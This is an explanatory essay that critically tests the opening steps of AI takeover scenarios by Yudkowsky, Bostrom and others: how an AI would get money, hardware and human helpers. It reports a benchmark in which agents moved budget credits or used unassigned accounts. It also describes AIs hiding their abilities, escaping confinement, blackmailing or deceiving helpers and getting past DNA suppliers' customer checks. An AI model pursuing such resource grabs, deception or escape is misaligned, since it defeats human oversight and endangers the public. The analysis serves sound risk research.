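# How AI takeover stories get their first money, hardware and helpers

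## What is a takeover story's first step, and how can it be tested?

A takeover story is a fictional narrative or an argued scenario in which an artificial intelligence (AI) gains control over humanity. Novelists wrote such stories to entertain. Since the 2000s, people who worry about the dangers of AI have also written them to make a point, usually that a machine cleverer than its makers would find a way to escape their control. The machine in these later stories is, or soon becomes, a superintelligence, which the *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, defines as a mind much more intelligent than any human. Sometimes the machine starts as a seed AI, a limited program that improves itself into a much stronger one.

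A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, stored on computers that belong to somebody else. However capable it is, it starts with no money, no hardware and no way to act physically. Most takeover stories need it to get some version of all three early on. Computing capacity, or compute, is usually measured in specialised chips (GPUs) or arithmetic operations, and it lets the AI run somewhere its developers cannot switch it off. Human helpers do things a program cannot, such as signing documents, carrying equipment and plugging it in. They may or may not know that their instructions come from an AI.

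An AI's starting resources are the first money, computers and helpers it gets beyond what its developers gave it. What the developers gave it matters because a story needs much less explanation if the AI begins with a company cloud account and a monthly budget than if it begins as a program on a sealed machine.

Everything later in the plot depends on the first step, which is also the one an ordinary reader can best judge. Anyone who has opened a bank account knows something about the identity checks that banks, exchanges and cloud companies run on customers, whereas few people can say whether a superintelligence could design self-copying nanomachines.

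### The main stories

- 2006: Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, imagined an AI that sends an order to a DNA synthesis provider, a company that makes DNA to a customer's sequence and ships it. The published version, Yudkowsky (2008), belongs to the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
- 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave his AI a phase of "covert preparation" in the book *Superintelligence*. A reading-group post, *Superintelligence 8*, summarises the chapter.
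- 2015: the blogger Tim Urban wrote about Turry, a robot that practises handwriting.
- 2022: the essayist Gwern Branwen published *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story about an AI that comes to think of itself as Clippy.
- 2022: the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argued from the number of copies of an AI that could run at once.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the story of an AI, Sable, into their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

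### Why an AI would want money at all

In the argued scenarios, an AI seeks money and computers even if nobody programmed it to, because they help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". In his *AGI-08 Talk* in March 2008, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It resists being switched off, because it could then play no more games. It also tries to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, because more space, time, energy and matter would help it play chess. Bostrom later gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and its usual form. He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations,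 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The weak point is the inference that an agent will seek power because power would help it reach its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, and he finds no good argument for it.

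Thorstad's objection has less force at the start of a takeover story than at the end. An AI could steal a few thousand dollars without being willing to sacrifice humanity. It would only need to be as unscrupulous as a petty embezzler, and many humans are. Thorstad also reports that when he gave the chatbot GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect everyone with tumours for research. That shows some grasp of morality, but a model gives up nothing by refusing in conversation. Better evidence would come from observing what models do when they have tools and a job to finish.

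*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests AI agents on seven simulated office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Two of the tasks resemble small versions of a takeover story's first step. In one, an agent whose cloud budget is running out can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In the other, an agent with a GPU job due can submit it under a higher-priority account that nobody assigned to it. The researchers ran ten models three times each through eight variants of every task and counted shortcut behaviour in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no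 comparable effect.

Current models do sometimes take what they were told to leave alone, mostly when they can't finish the work any other way. The researchers note that their label describes an action and does not settle its cause. The agents were also doing tasks assigned to them within a company. None was setting itself up independently, and the benchmark was not designed to test whether one could.

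Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He finds at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but doubts how much it predicts, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He concludes that the idea predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Using this conclusion to explain a takeover story's first step would be circular, because that step has to make it believable that a program with no money has such a chance. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) also treats convergence as something that holds under certain conditions and needs evidence.

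Even if instrumental convergence gives every AI a reason to want money, it doesn't explain how an AI would get its first hundred dollars.

### Five questions for a first step

Casual talk about AI risk includes sentences like this invented one: "It made money on the stock market and bought servers." A listener who already believes the AI is brilliant will probably accept this without question. A more careful reader can ask five questions about it: what the AI has beforehand, what it gains, how it gains it, what reason the author gives for thinking that method would work, and what the world must already contain.

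| Question | "It made money on the stock market" | "and bought servers" |
|---|---|---|
| What does the AI have? | A program on its developers' computers; presumably an internet connection | The trading profits |
| What does it gain? | Money, amount unknown | Compute, amount unknown |
| By what means? | Trading | A purchase |
| What reason does the author give? | None | None, beyond the money |
| What must already exist? | A brokerage account, a first stake, a way past identity checks | A seller, a delivery address, a room with power, somebody to plug the machines in |

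The answers sort the material into three categories. An argued step is one the author supports with a reason, mechanism, precedent or number that a reader can check. An asserted step is one the author explains only by the AI's intelligence. A presupposed condition is something the world must already contain for a step to work. An argued step can still rest on a condition that the author never mentions.

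Both halves of the invented sentence are asserted, and the second leaves out a person. An AI with no hands needs someone to sign for physical servers, so the author has given it a helper without noticing. If the AI rents cloud machines instead, it doesn't need that person, but it does have to get through the cloud company's sign-up procedure.

The first half could easily be turned into an argued step that readers can check. Suppose it read: "It found $1,000 in an account that a programmer had left open, gained 5% a trading day by predicting small price movements, and had a million dollars in about seven months." The arithmetic is right, since $1,000 growing at 5% a day passes a million after 142 trading days. At 1% a day, reaching a million takes 695 trading days, or close to three years, and even that slower rate multiplies the money about twelvefold each year, which no ordinary investor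 should expect to keep up. A reader may also doubt that the broker would ask no questions, or that the programmer would never look at the account.

Scale also matters here. In the comments under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a trading AI that gathers trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would shut down electronic trading before letting a single actor become so dominant. That answer is reasonable for trillions, but it has little bearing on the first million, which could go unnoticed in a large market and is all the invented sentence requires.

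The categories record how much support an author gives for a step. Judging whether the step would succeed in the world requires outside evidence. The seven-month version is argued but still hard to believe, and an asserted step may describe something easy that the author did not bother to spell out.

A first step that rests on brilliance alone counts as asserted, even if the author's general view of intelligence is correct. Some writers would call this standard unfair to superintelligence. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) holds that a sufficiently powerful mind with any reasonable channel to the outside world will not find it difficult to work its way up to overpowering capabilities. On that view, asking for the details is like asking a chess novice to list the moves by which a grandmaster will beat him. The novice can't do it, but he is right to expect to lose. This is a good argument about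 a contest already under way, but a grandmaster starts with a full set of pieces, and the first step of a takeover story has to explain how the AI gets its first money, hardware and helpers.

### What the story is for

How much an asserted first step matters depends on the author's purpose. The author may want, for example, to forecast what will happen, to prove that at least one path to takeover exists, or to help readers imagine something they would otherwise dismiss.

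A takeover story is hardest to defend as a forecast, because its first step must be likely, and so must every later step, given the ones before. If each step has an 80% chance, a five-step story has about a 33% chance of coming true, and a ten-step story about 11%. Few people who write takeover stories claim to be forecasting. In *Resources for Part II*, the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction", that the future could go many other ways, and that readers should not fixate on one narrative, even where each choice in it looks plausible in isolation.

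A takeover story meant to prove that a path exists need not be likely, but every step must be possible for an AI of the assumed ability, and every condition it presupposes must actually hold. Yudkowsky uses the DNA story in *AGI Ruin* this way, calling it his "lower-bound model" of how a superintelligence could kill everyone. He means that a more capable mind could do at least as well as a plan a human thought up, and he does not expect events to follow this story. This standard is looser than a forecaster's about likelihood but stricter about showing that each step is possible. An improbable first step does not weaken the proof, but an impossible one breaks that path, and one that is merely asserted leaves the proof incomplete.

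Gwern asks for less in the introduction to *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, which offers the story as something that may "help stretch your imagination" and make the machine learning of 2022 look strange again. Even a rather unlikely first step can do that if it is coherent. Gwern also limits the story to known kinds of neural network and known effects of scaling them up, which gives readers a reason to hold the machine learning to a higher standard than the finances. The story can still serve its purpose if the AI's fund-raising is far-fetched, but citing the fund-raising as evidence that an AI could pay its own way goes beyond what Gwern claims.

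In practice the purposes blur, and critics have complained about it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the 2025 book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies, devote one of the book's three parts entirely to a story, and do not lay out their premises clearly. The supplement answers that stories can be compelling in ways that dry reasoning cannot, and that trying to imagine the future concretely is valuable. Both points can be true, but a compelling story also makes it easy to overlook a missing step, especially when the step is covered by a phrase like "it made money on the stock market," which takes less than two seconds to read.

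## How does the mail-order DNA story reach a laboratory?

Yudkowsky would not accept "it made money on the stock market" either, though for a different reason. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he lists stock-market profits, patents and groundbreaking papers among the things people expect from an AI when they picture it as a human genius. He thinks people who picture it this way may greatly underestimate its abilities. In his own scenario, the AI emails a laboratory without trading stocks first.

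### Five links and a week

The scenario starts with how slowly human brains work. The fastest human neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and nerve signals travel at half a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky infers that physics would allow a brain a million times faster than ours, which would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Couriers and laboratory equipment would not speed up with it. He asks readers to imagine human civilisation shut in a box and able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few microns a second. The people inside would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms as quickly as possible.

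The faster arms he has in mind are molecular nanotechnology: machines the size of molecules that build things, including more machines, by putting molecules or atoms exactly where they should go. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out in 1992 how such machines might operate. Yudkowsky then gives "one imaginable fast pathway" to them:

1. The AI solves protein folding well enough to write DNA whose proteins will do particular jobs in a complex chemical process.
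2. It emails the DNA sequences to one or more online laboratories that make DNA to order and send it by courier.
3. It goes online to look for somebody who will accept the delivery and mix the vials. This helper could be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" with a cover story.
4. The proteins form a very primitive machine that works in water and obeys instructions from outside, perhaps sounds from a speaker attached to the beaker.
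5. The AI uses this machine to build a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky estimates that the whole sequence would take "imaginably, on the order of a week" from the moment the AI can solve protein folding. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, a week is equivalent to about 19,500 years of thought. He says this is only the scenario he thought of himself, and that with that long to think he might find a better way. Shortly before telling the story, he also warns that each added detail makes a story less likely to come true but often makes it sound more likely.

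He does stand by the method. He compares the AI to a hacker who combines several small weaknesses to gain full control of a computer, and who tries another path whenever one is blocked. Showing that one step fails therefore doesn't refute the general claim. But the comparison doesn't give readers one complete path, and Yudkowsky was still using the mail-order DNA path 16 years later.

### The 2022 version

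In *AGI Ruin*, the AI gets access to the internet, emails DNA sequences to one of the many firms that will send back proteins, and bribes or persuades somebody to mix them in a beaker. This version drops the blackmail, the loudspeaker and the one-week timescale, and the helper now has no idea that an AI is involved. The proteins form a "first-stage nanofactory", which builds the real machinery. Yudkowsky describes that machinery in much more detail than before, as "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight, make copies of themselves from the elements in air, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

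The contents of the vials have changed too. The laboratories in the 2008 text offer "DNA synthesis, peptide sequencing, and FedEx delivery", but sequencing a peptide (a short protein chain) means reading it, and the story requires making one. Asimov Press, a publisher of essays on biology, describes the usual route. A scientist designs a protein on a computer, works out the DNA sequence that encodes it and sends that to a company, which posts back the DNA. Somebody then has to put the DNA into cells, whose ribosomes build the protein. Chemists can also join a protein's building blocks directly, but they need specialised equipment.

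Mixing vials of DNA in a kitchen produces a mixture of DNA, not proteins. In the first version, the helper must therefore have laboratory skills that Yudkowsky doesn't mention, or a second company must make the proteins. The 2022 version fixes this by having the firm send proteins. Such services exist, but they cost more and take longer than ordering DNA alone, which makes the original one-week timeline harder to meet.

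### What each link rests on

Yudkowsky supports some parts of this scenario better than others. Its strengths and weaknesses matter beyond his chapter because Bostrom reused the scenario in 2014, and the handwriting robot Turry also orders from synthesis laboratories.

| Part of the story | What Yudkowsky offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Solving protein folding | Speed of thought; in 2022, the success of AlphaFold | Argued for predicting shapes, asserted for designing machines |
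| Ordering the DNA | Laboratories that already sell it, some with 72-hour turnaround | Argued, on the condition that they accept the customer |
| Finding a helper | Payment, blackmail or deception | Asserted, with a choice of means |
| Getting a primitive machine that works | A comparison with ribosomes | Asserted |
| Building better machines | Drexler's calculations | Argued as physics, asserted as engineering |
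| The first money | Nothing | Missing |

The laboratories and couriers are the most solid part of the story, because readers could check in 2006 that they existed and still can. The list of ways to get a helper is weaker than it looks. People have certainly done odd jobs for money, under threat or because somebody lied to them, but that does not show that any of these methods would produce the right person with the right equipment within the week.

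The story doesn't account for the money the AI has to spend. The laboratory charges for DNA, the courier charges for delivery, and a helper who is "paid" or bribed expects something in return. Yudkowsky seems to have thought of money as a distraction. In an older retelling, which one reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the superintelligence turns to synthesis laboratories "rather than bothering with the digital counters that humans call money".

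The DNA may not cost much. Standard orders in the mid-2020s cost roughly ten cents per letter, so fifty genes of a thousand letters each come to about $5,000. A human accomplice could put that on a credit card, and a modest theft could also cover it. But the AI in this story starts with only an internet connection, and it also needs an account in somebody's name. It must either get the money before it can pay a helper or deceive a stranger well enough that they spend several thousand dollars before anything arrives in the post.

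### From the shape of a protein to a machine

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. When Yudkowsky first told the story, scientists could not reliably work out the shape from the sequence of amino acids. He recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict the shape without planet-sized computers. He writes that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2.

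He is right about that. AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI company DeepMind, did so well in the field's blind test in 2020 that the organisers regarded the problem as largely solved for single proteins. DeepMind trained it within a few weeks, using no more specialised chips than many companies could afford. The confident objection that intelligence could never do this cheaply failed within 15 years.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratory scientists had determined over several decades. The AI in the mail-order story could download the same data, but it would find no measurements of an artificial machine unlike anything in nature, because nobody has made one.

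Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence is also a different task from designing a protein that does a job. A designer has to find a sequence that will do the job, which means knowing what shape would work, how the protein will move and what else it will stick to. Yudkowsky's first link requires design, since the AI must produce proteins that "fill specific functional roles". His remark about AlphaFold answers the critics who doubted prediction, but it does not address design.

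The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised both achievements. A blog post by the software company Wolfram (2025) describes how the laureate David Baker's group took random amino-acid sequences in 2021 and altered them by computer until they resembled those of real proteins. The group then made 129 of its designs in the laboratory. Only 27, about one in five, behaved like well-formed proteins of the expected kind, and the researchers had to make all 129 to identify them.

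The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, made the same distinction in an undated post. It called a set of custom proteins probably one of the most direct routes to molecular machinery. It added that people could already build any protein they liked, but didn't know how to design the ones that would do what was needed.

By 2025, designers could create proteins from scratch that attach to a chosen target, including some that neutralise snake venom, and Baker's laboratory had designed working enzymes after rounds of computation and testing. Chai Discovery, a company that sells protein design, reported that 16% of the antibodies its Chai-2 model designed attached to their targets. It tested up to 20 designs on each of 52 targets, and for half of the targets at least one design attached. These are the company's own figures, and newer tools have probably improved on them.

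Some targets must be much harder than others. If every design had the same 16% chance of success, 20 attempts would include at least one success for about 97% of targets, but the real figure was 50%. Attaching to a target is also simple compared with what the proteins in the beaker have to do. They must find each other, hold together, respond to instructions and build something else. Yudkowsky compares the result to the ribosome, a natural machine that in bacteria has about 50 proteins and three strands of RNA.

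Suppose a much simpler machine needed only five new parts, each with a 16% chance of working. All five would work in about one attempt in 9,500. If the AI ordered 20 versions of each part, there would be a good chance that the vials included a working set. But there are 3.2 million ways to choose one version of each part, and the person mixing them would not know which combination to use.

A believer in the story can reply that a superintelligence would design far better proteins than Chai-2. If each part were 99% reliable, a machine with 50 parts would work about 60% of the time. Nothing in physics rules out 99% reliability, but the story's boldest assumption is that a superintelligence could achieve it with parts nobody has ever tested. Thinking faster wouldn't be enough if it lacked the necessary data.

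### The missing experiments

Yudkowsky's timetable leaves little room for mistakes. With a 72-hour turnaround and a day for delivery, one order takes four days of the week, and a second would bring the total to eight. Even if the 72 hours include delivery, two orders would leave the AI only one day to find its helper, mix the vials and build the later machines.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They mainly argue that nature already contains such machines. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Ribosomes make any protein they are given instructions for, and those proteins can in turn produce other materials, such as bone. They argue that an intelligent designer could use ribosomes in ways that never evolved,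 because evolution can only proceed by small changes that are each immediately useful.

This is a good reason to believe that microscopic factories can exist and that better ones than algae are possible. It gives no reason to think that somebody could design one without experiments. Evolution involved billions of years of trial and error in living organisms. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that designing such technology is mostly a challenge for thought, and they don't expect that the testing phase "has to be all that long".

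Elsewhere on the same page they give a reason to expect otherwise. They say that a first idea for a very new and complex design is almost guaranteed to run into problems somewhere, using the example of an artificial red blood cell that the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. They mean this as a warning against dismissing a whole technology because one design fails, but it applies equally to the first design in the beaker, unless the AI is so capable that its first attempt is as good as someone else's hundredth. They may believe that, but then the story depends entirely on the AI's ability.

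A second page of the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, accepts that thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. It compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only two and a half times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence would also reduce the time spent on experiments, since a cleverer mind learns more from each one and can run many at once.

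In the mail-order DNA story, most of the time is spent waiting for deliveries, which take days each, while the AI's thinking takes seconds. At four days a round, ten rounds of ordering and testing would take about 40 days, and fifty would take 200. A takeover that takes seven months instead of one week is still a takeover, so in that respect the delay does little to weaken Yudkowsky's larger case.

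Needing repeated experiments changes what the AI requires at the start. A stranger could mix some vials once in an afternoon, but fifty rounds of experiments need someone who comes back every few days, measures the results accurately and has the instruments to do it. They also need fifty times the money and give suppliers fifty chances to question what the customer is making. The AI then needs a laboratory with staff, and the scenario contains no account of how it would get one.

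*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by Epoch AI researchers who study trends in AI, describes a wider version of this gap. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but much less about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It proposes picking one technology, defining it exactly, and stating what the AIs can do and what physical equipment they have. For the mail-order story, such a study would have to estimate how many experiments it takes to get from a computer design to a working machine. Yudkowsky doesn't give this number, though the story's timetable depends on it more than on anything else.

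### What became of the diamondoid bacteria

The later links have attracted more detailed criticism than the early ones, mainly because of the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". A computational physicist who writes as titotal searched the scientific literature for it and found nothing (*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, 2023). The earliest use he could find was a tweet from September 2021, and nearly all the others came from Yudkowsky or people quoting him. The closest real research was on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, an attempt to build diamond-like structures by pressing atoms into place with a tiny tool.

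A group that included Freitas set out in the early 2000s to build a factory this way. It expected to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. Almost all its publications were theoretical. In one simulation, the team tried to use a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. With the better of two tools, the pair lifted off with the tool in four out of five runs. A later paper claimed that a more advanced simulation succeeded every time.

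Only one experimental group joined the project, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images of the surface. Without a clear image, researchers can't tell whether an atom has gone where it should. The team switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and built a switch that a tool could flip. Moriarty said that science was a very long way from Yudkowsky's scenario. titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they ever came, and noted that Yudkowsky had predicted in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

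In the comments, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the obvious reply that the current rate of research has little to do with a superintelligence. He was interested in whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years. He thought there was about an 80% chance that a self-copying diamondoid factory is possible at all, while titotal put the chance between zero and 10%. Both gave at least a 95% chance that some self-copying machine more impressive than existing life is possible if it can use any material, though titotal said he had no idea how much more impressive.

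Much of their disagreement about physics therefore concerned diamond, which the mail-order story doesn't need. They also disagreed about laboratories, which are essential to it. titotal argued that if a secretive AI employed people in a laboratory, the work would go at human speed. If it wanted to replace them with an automated laboratory, it would need people to build that, probably over more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought a couple of years might be enough, with the humans acting as the AI's hands. But he was assuming a million superintelligences and an obedient nation to serve them, and he said he had not claimed they would work in secret, which would make the task significantly harder.

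The exchange weakens the beaker story more than either of them said. Kokotajlo was defending the possibility of nanotechnology, and to make a timeline of a few years plausible, he assumed his AIs were in charge of a country, whereas Yudkowsky's AI has one helper and a week. Kokotajlo's version may be a reasonable forecast of what superintelligences could do with a country, but an AI in that position already has its first money, hardware and helpers.

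On LessWrong, another forum, readers of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* objected that the details didn't matter, since highly engineered living bacteria could do the same damage. One replied that when the proposed mechanism changes after criticism, confidence in the conclusion should fall at least a little. That seems right, but how far it should fall depends on how much of that confidence came from the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rely much on the mechanism. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, they deliberately left any general ability to manufacture things atom by atom out of the Sable story, although they still think a superintelligence would probably have one.

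### Would a provider fill the order?

The step in the story that looked most plausible in 2006 has since changed. In June of that year, the *Guardian* reported that it had bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA by mail order and received it at a home in London. Yudkowsky dated his draft 31 August 2006. At the time, a story in which a laboratory filled a stranger's order without much thought was close to the facts.

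Many DNA synthesis providers now ask who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material, and compare the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen both customers and orders in this way. The group says its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes.

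Governments have done less than the industry to get DNA orders screened. In the United States, the White House science office issued a framework in 2024 that told federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. At the end of 2025, no general federal law required providers to screen orders. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree on it before it becomes binding.

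Published tests suggest that voluntary checks are uneven at best. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, in an exercise approved by the FBI, 36 of 38 providers sent them material from a dangerous virus that screening should have stopped. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published a test, run entirely on computers, of whether screening software could detect known harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The programs initially missed many of the redesigned versions. After their makers updated them, they caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

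These tests screen for known dangers, but the DNA that Yudkowsky's AI orders codes for proteins that have never existed and belong to no known virus or toxin, so the tests give a provider no particular reason to stop the order. The check on the customer is a bigger obstacle. Many providers sell only to companies and institutions, and they expect an account, a delivery address and a person who can answer questions about the work. An AI with only an email address would have to get all of these through somebody else, most easily a scientist who already has an account with the provider and who could also turn the DNA into protein. Such a scientist is much harder to find than one person on the internet who will mix some vials, and much more likely to ask what the proteins are for.

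## What does Bostrom's covert preparation phase explain?

Bostrom reprints the mail-order DNA scenario in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014) and doesn't see the need for a person to mix the vials as much of an obstacle. He writes that finding a gullible internet user and persuading them to follow simple instructions takes only human skill, and that people do it every day. He is right about simple instructions, but he concedes in an endnote the larger problem that where clever design can't replace physical experiments, a superintelligence's advantage may depend on what equipment it can use.

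Bostrom presents the DNA scenario in a text box. The surrounding chapter gives a more general account of how a superintelligence "starting as mere software" could take control of the world. Unlike Yudkowsky, Bostrom includes a way for the AI to escape confinement and a way for it to get money.

### Four phases

Bostrom asks readers to suppose that the AI wants power and that no other mind is its equal. He then imagines events in this order:

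1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a seed AI. Human programmers do most of the work of improving it at first, and the AI gradually takes over more of it.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, and its abilities shoot up until it is "strongly superintelligent".
3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and gathers what it needs.
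4. **Overt implementation.** The AI is now strong enough to drop the secrecy. It might begin with a "strike" that wipes out humanity or, if nobody can stop it, simply build over the places where people live.

The AI gets its starting resources during covert preparation, when it is already the most capable mind on Earth. Its developers provide for it while it is weak, so Bostrom never has to show a weak program earning its first hundred dollars.

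Bostrom describes the covert phase in three paragraphs. He says the AI's plan must not be so stupid that present-day humans can see why it would fail, and that this rules out many science fiction stories in which the humans win. The AI may pretend to be cooperative and docile. If its developers keep it on an isolated computer, it can talk them into connecting it to the internet or break out through a security flaw. Spreading to other computers gives it more hardware and information, which make it more intelligent. It may also earn money, legally or illegally, and buy computing power and data.

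To act physically, the AI could take control of robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to serve as its "legs and hands", or use money it has made online to buy services and influence. Bostrom thinks one compliant accomplice would probably be enough to complete the phase.

Bostrom gives no sums of money, no timetable and no example of a purchase. He warns readers not to fixate on the details, which he says are unknowable and only illustrative. Like Yudkowsky, he treats any concrete scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. His three paragraphs are a sensible list of options for an AI that already has the necessary abilities, but they don't explain how any of the options would work.

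### Six superpowers

Bostrom's explanation is a list of six "cognitive superpowers", each the ability to do one strategically important kind of task extremely well.

| Superpower | What the AI could do with it | Starting resources |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent | None directly, but it can lead to the other five abilities |
| Strategizing | Achieve distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents | None directly |
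| Social manipulation | Recruit people, persuade its guards to release it, sway states and organisations | Helpers |
| Hacking | Take over computers, escape confinement, steal money, hijack infrastructure and military robots | Compute and money |
| Technology research | Create weapons, surveillance systems and ways to colonise space | None directly |
| Economic productivity | Earn wealth and buy influence, services and hardware | Money, which can buy compute and helpers |

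Hacking and social manipulation together supply the money, hardware and helpers, so the AI could manage without earning anything. Bostrom puts economic productivity in brackets in his diagram of the four phases.

Bostrom also mentions that an AI good only at strategy might begin more quietly, by arranging for its programmers to concentrate on making it more intelligent. Its developers would then be its first helpers, and they would also pay for the hardware. This may be the most believable first step in the chapter, because AI companies already spend heavily on improving their most promising models.

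Almost everything in the covert phase depends on what Bostrom means by a superpower. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, the AI must be highly skilled compared with the people or machines it is up against, such as rivals, the targets of its persuasion and computer security experts. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, it must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a much higher standard. The summary in *Superintelligence 8* applies this higher standard to all six superpowers, but the book applies it only to the last three.

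Even by the lower standard, an AI with the hacking superpower can outdo the experts trying to keep it out, so it can get into their computers. The standard for economic productivity is far higher than a first step requires. Bostrom notes that a specialised AI earning its owners several billion dollars a year would not meet it, because the rest of the world economy is about 10,000 times larger. An AI that could out-produce humanity could easily pay for servers. Its ability to get money and helpers therefore follows almost by definition from the assumption that it has these superpowers.

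Bostrom also infers from his definition that only one agent can have a given superpower at a time. If a security team had an AI nearly as good at hacking as the one trying to escape, neither AI would have the superpower, and the outcome of the escape attempt would be uncertain.

### The same phase with a strong human team

To see how much the superpowers contribute, suppose the AI were only as good as a strong human team at each task. It would be as persuasive as a group of experienced fraudsters, as good at hacking as a competent security consultancy, and as productive as a small software company.

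An AI sold as a good software engineer would have less need to hide its abilities, since nobody would be alarmed to find that it writes software well. It would have a harder time hiding its intentions than human conspirators do, because its developers can record what it writes, run the same test on it a thousand times and alter it if they dislike the result.

Escape would be possible but risky. Skilled people break into well-defended companies, but they often fail, and one failed attempt might lead the developers to shut the AI down. If it escaped, it could try to rent computers and look for paid work. A small software company can earn a million dollars, but its founders have passports and bank accounts, and the AI would have to find somebody willing to lend it theirs. It could probably persuade a few strangers to run errands.

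An AI at this level would therefore have a fair chance of getting some money, hardware and a few helpers, and a fair chance of being caught while trying. It would have no obvious way to get from there to ruling the world. Thousands of strong human teams already exist, including companies, criminal gangs and intelligence agencies, and none has managed it. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, which defends much of Bostrom's case, makes the same observation about governments and corporations. It also gives Bostrom's answer, which is that large human organisations suffer from bureaucracy and from members who pursue their own interests, while the parts of an AI need not have separate interests.

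In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter thought a single exceptional ability might be enough. An AI that was outstanding at hacking or business could raise a lot of money, then use ordinary powers of persuasion to get human researchers to help improve it. This story requires fewer assumptions than Bostrom's, but the AI must still be exceptional at something.

The AI might also have a smaller goal than taking over the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, suggests that an AI might turn against its creators only to gain more freedom of action or the ability to resist takeover by more powerful AIs. He uses the term "Major Strategic Advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, which can be far less than a takeover requires. An AI with such limited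 aims might attempt Bostrom's covert phase without any superpowers. Superpowers matter much more for whether it could go on to take over the world.

### Davis's elephant

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans evolved had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to us what a human is to a mouse. Davis asks what would happen if it were more like an elephant, which has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't control the mouse's life.

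Davis also accuses Bostrom of treating great intelligence as "virtual omnipotence". He gives little weight to speed, because if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do anything the faster one can if its owner waits ten times as long.

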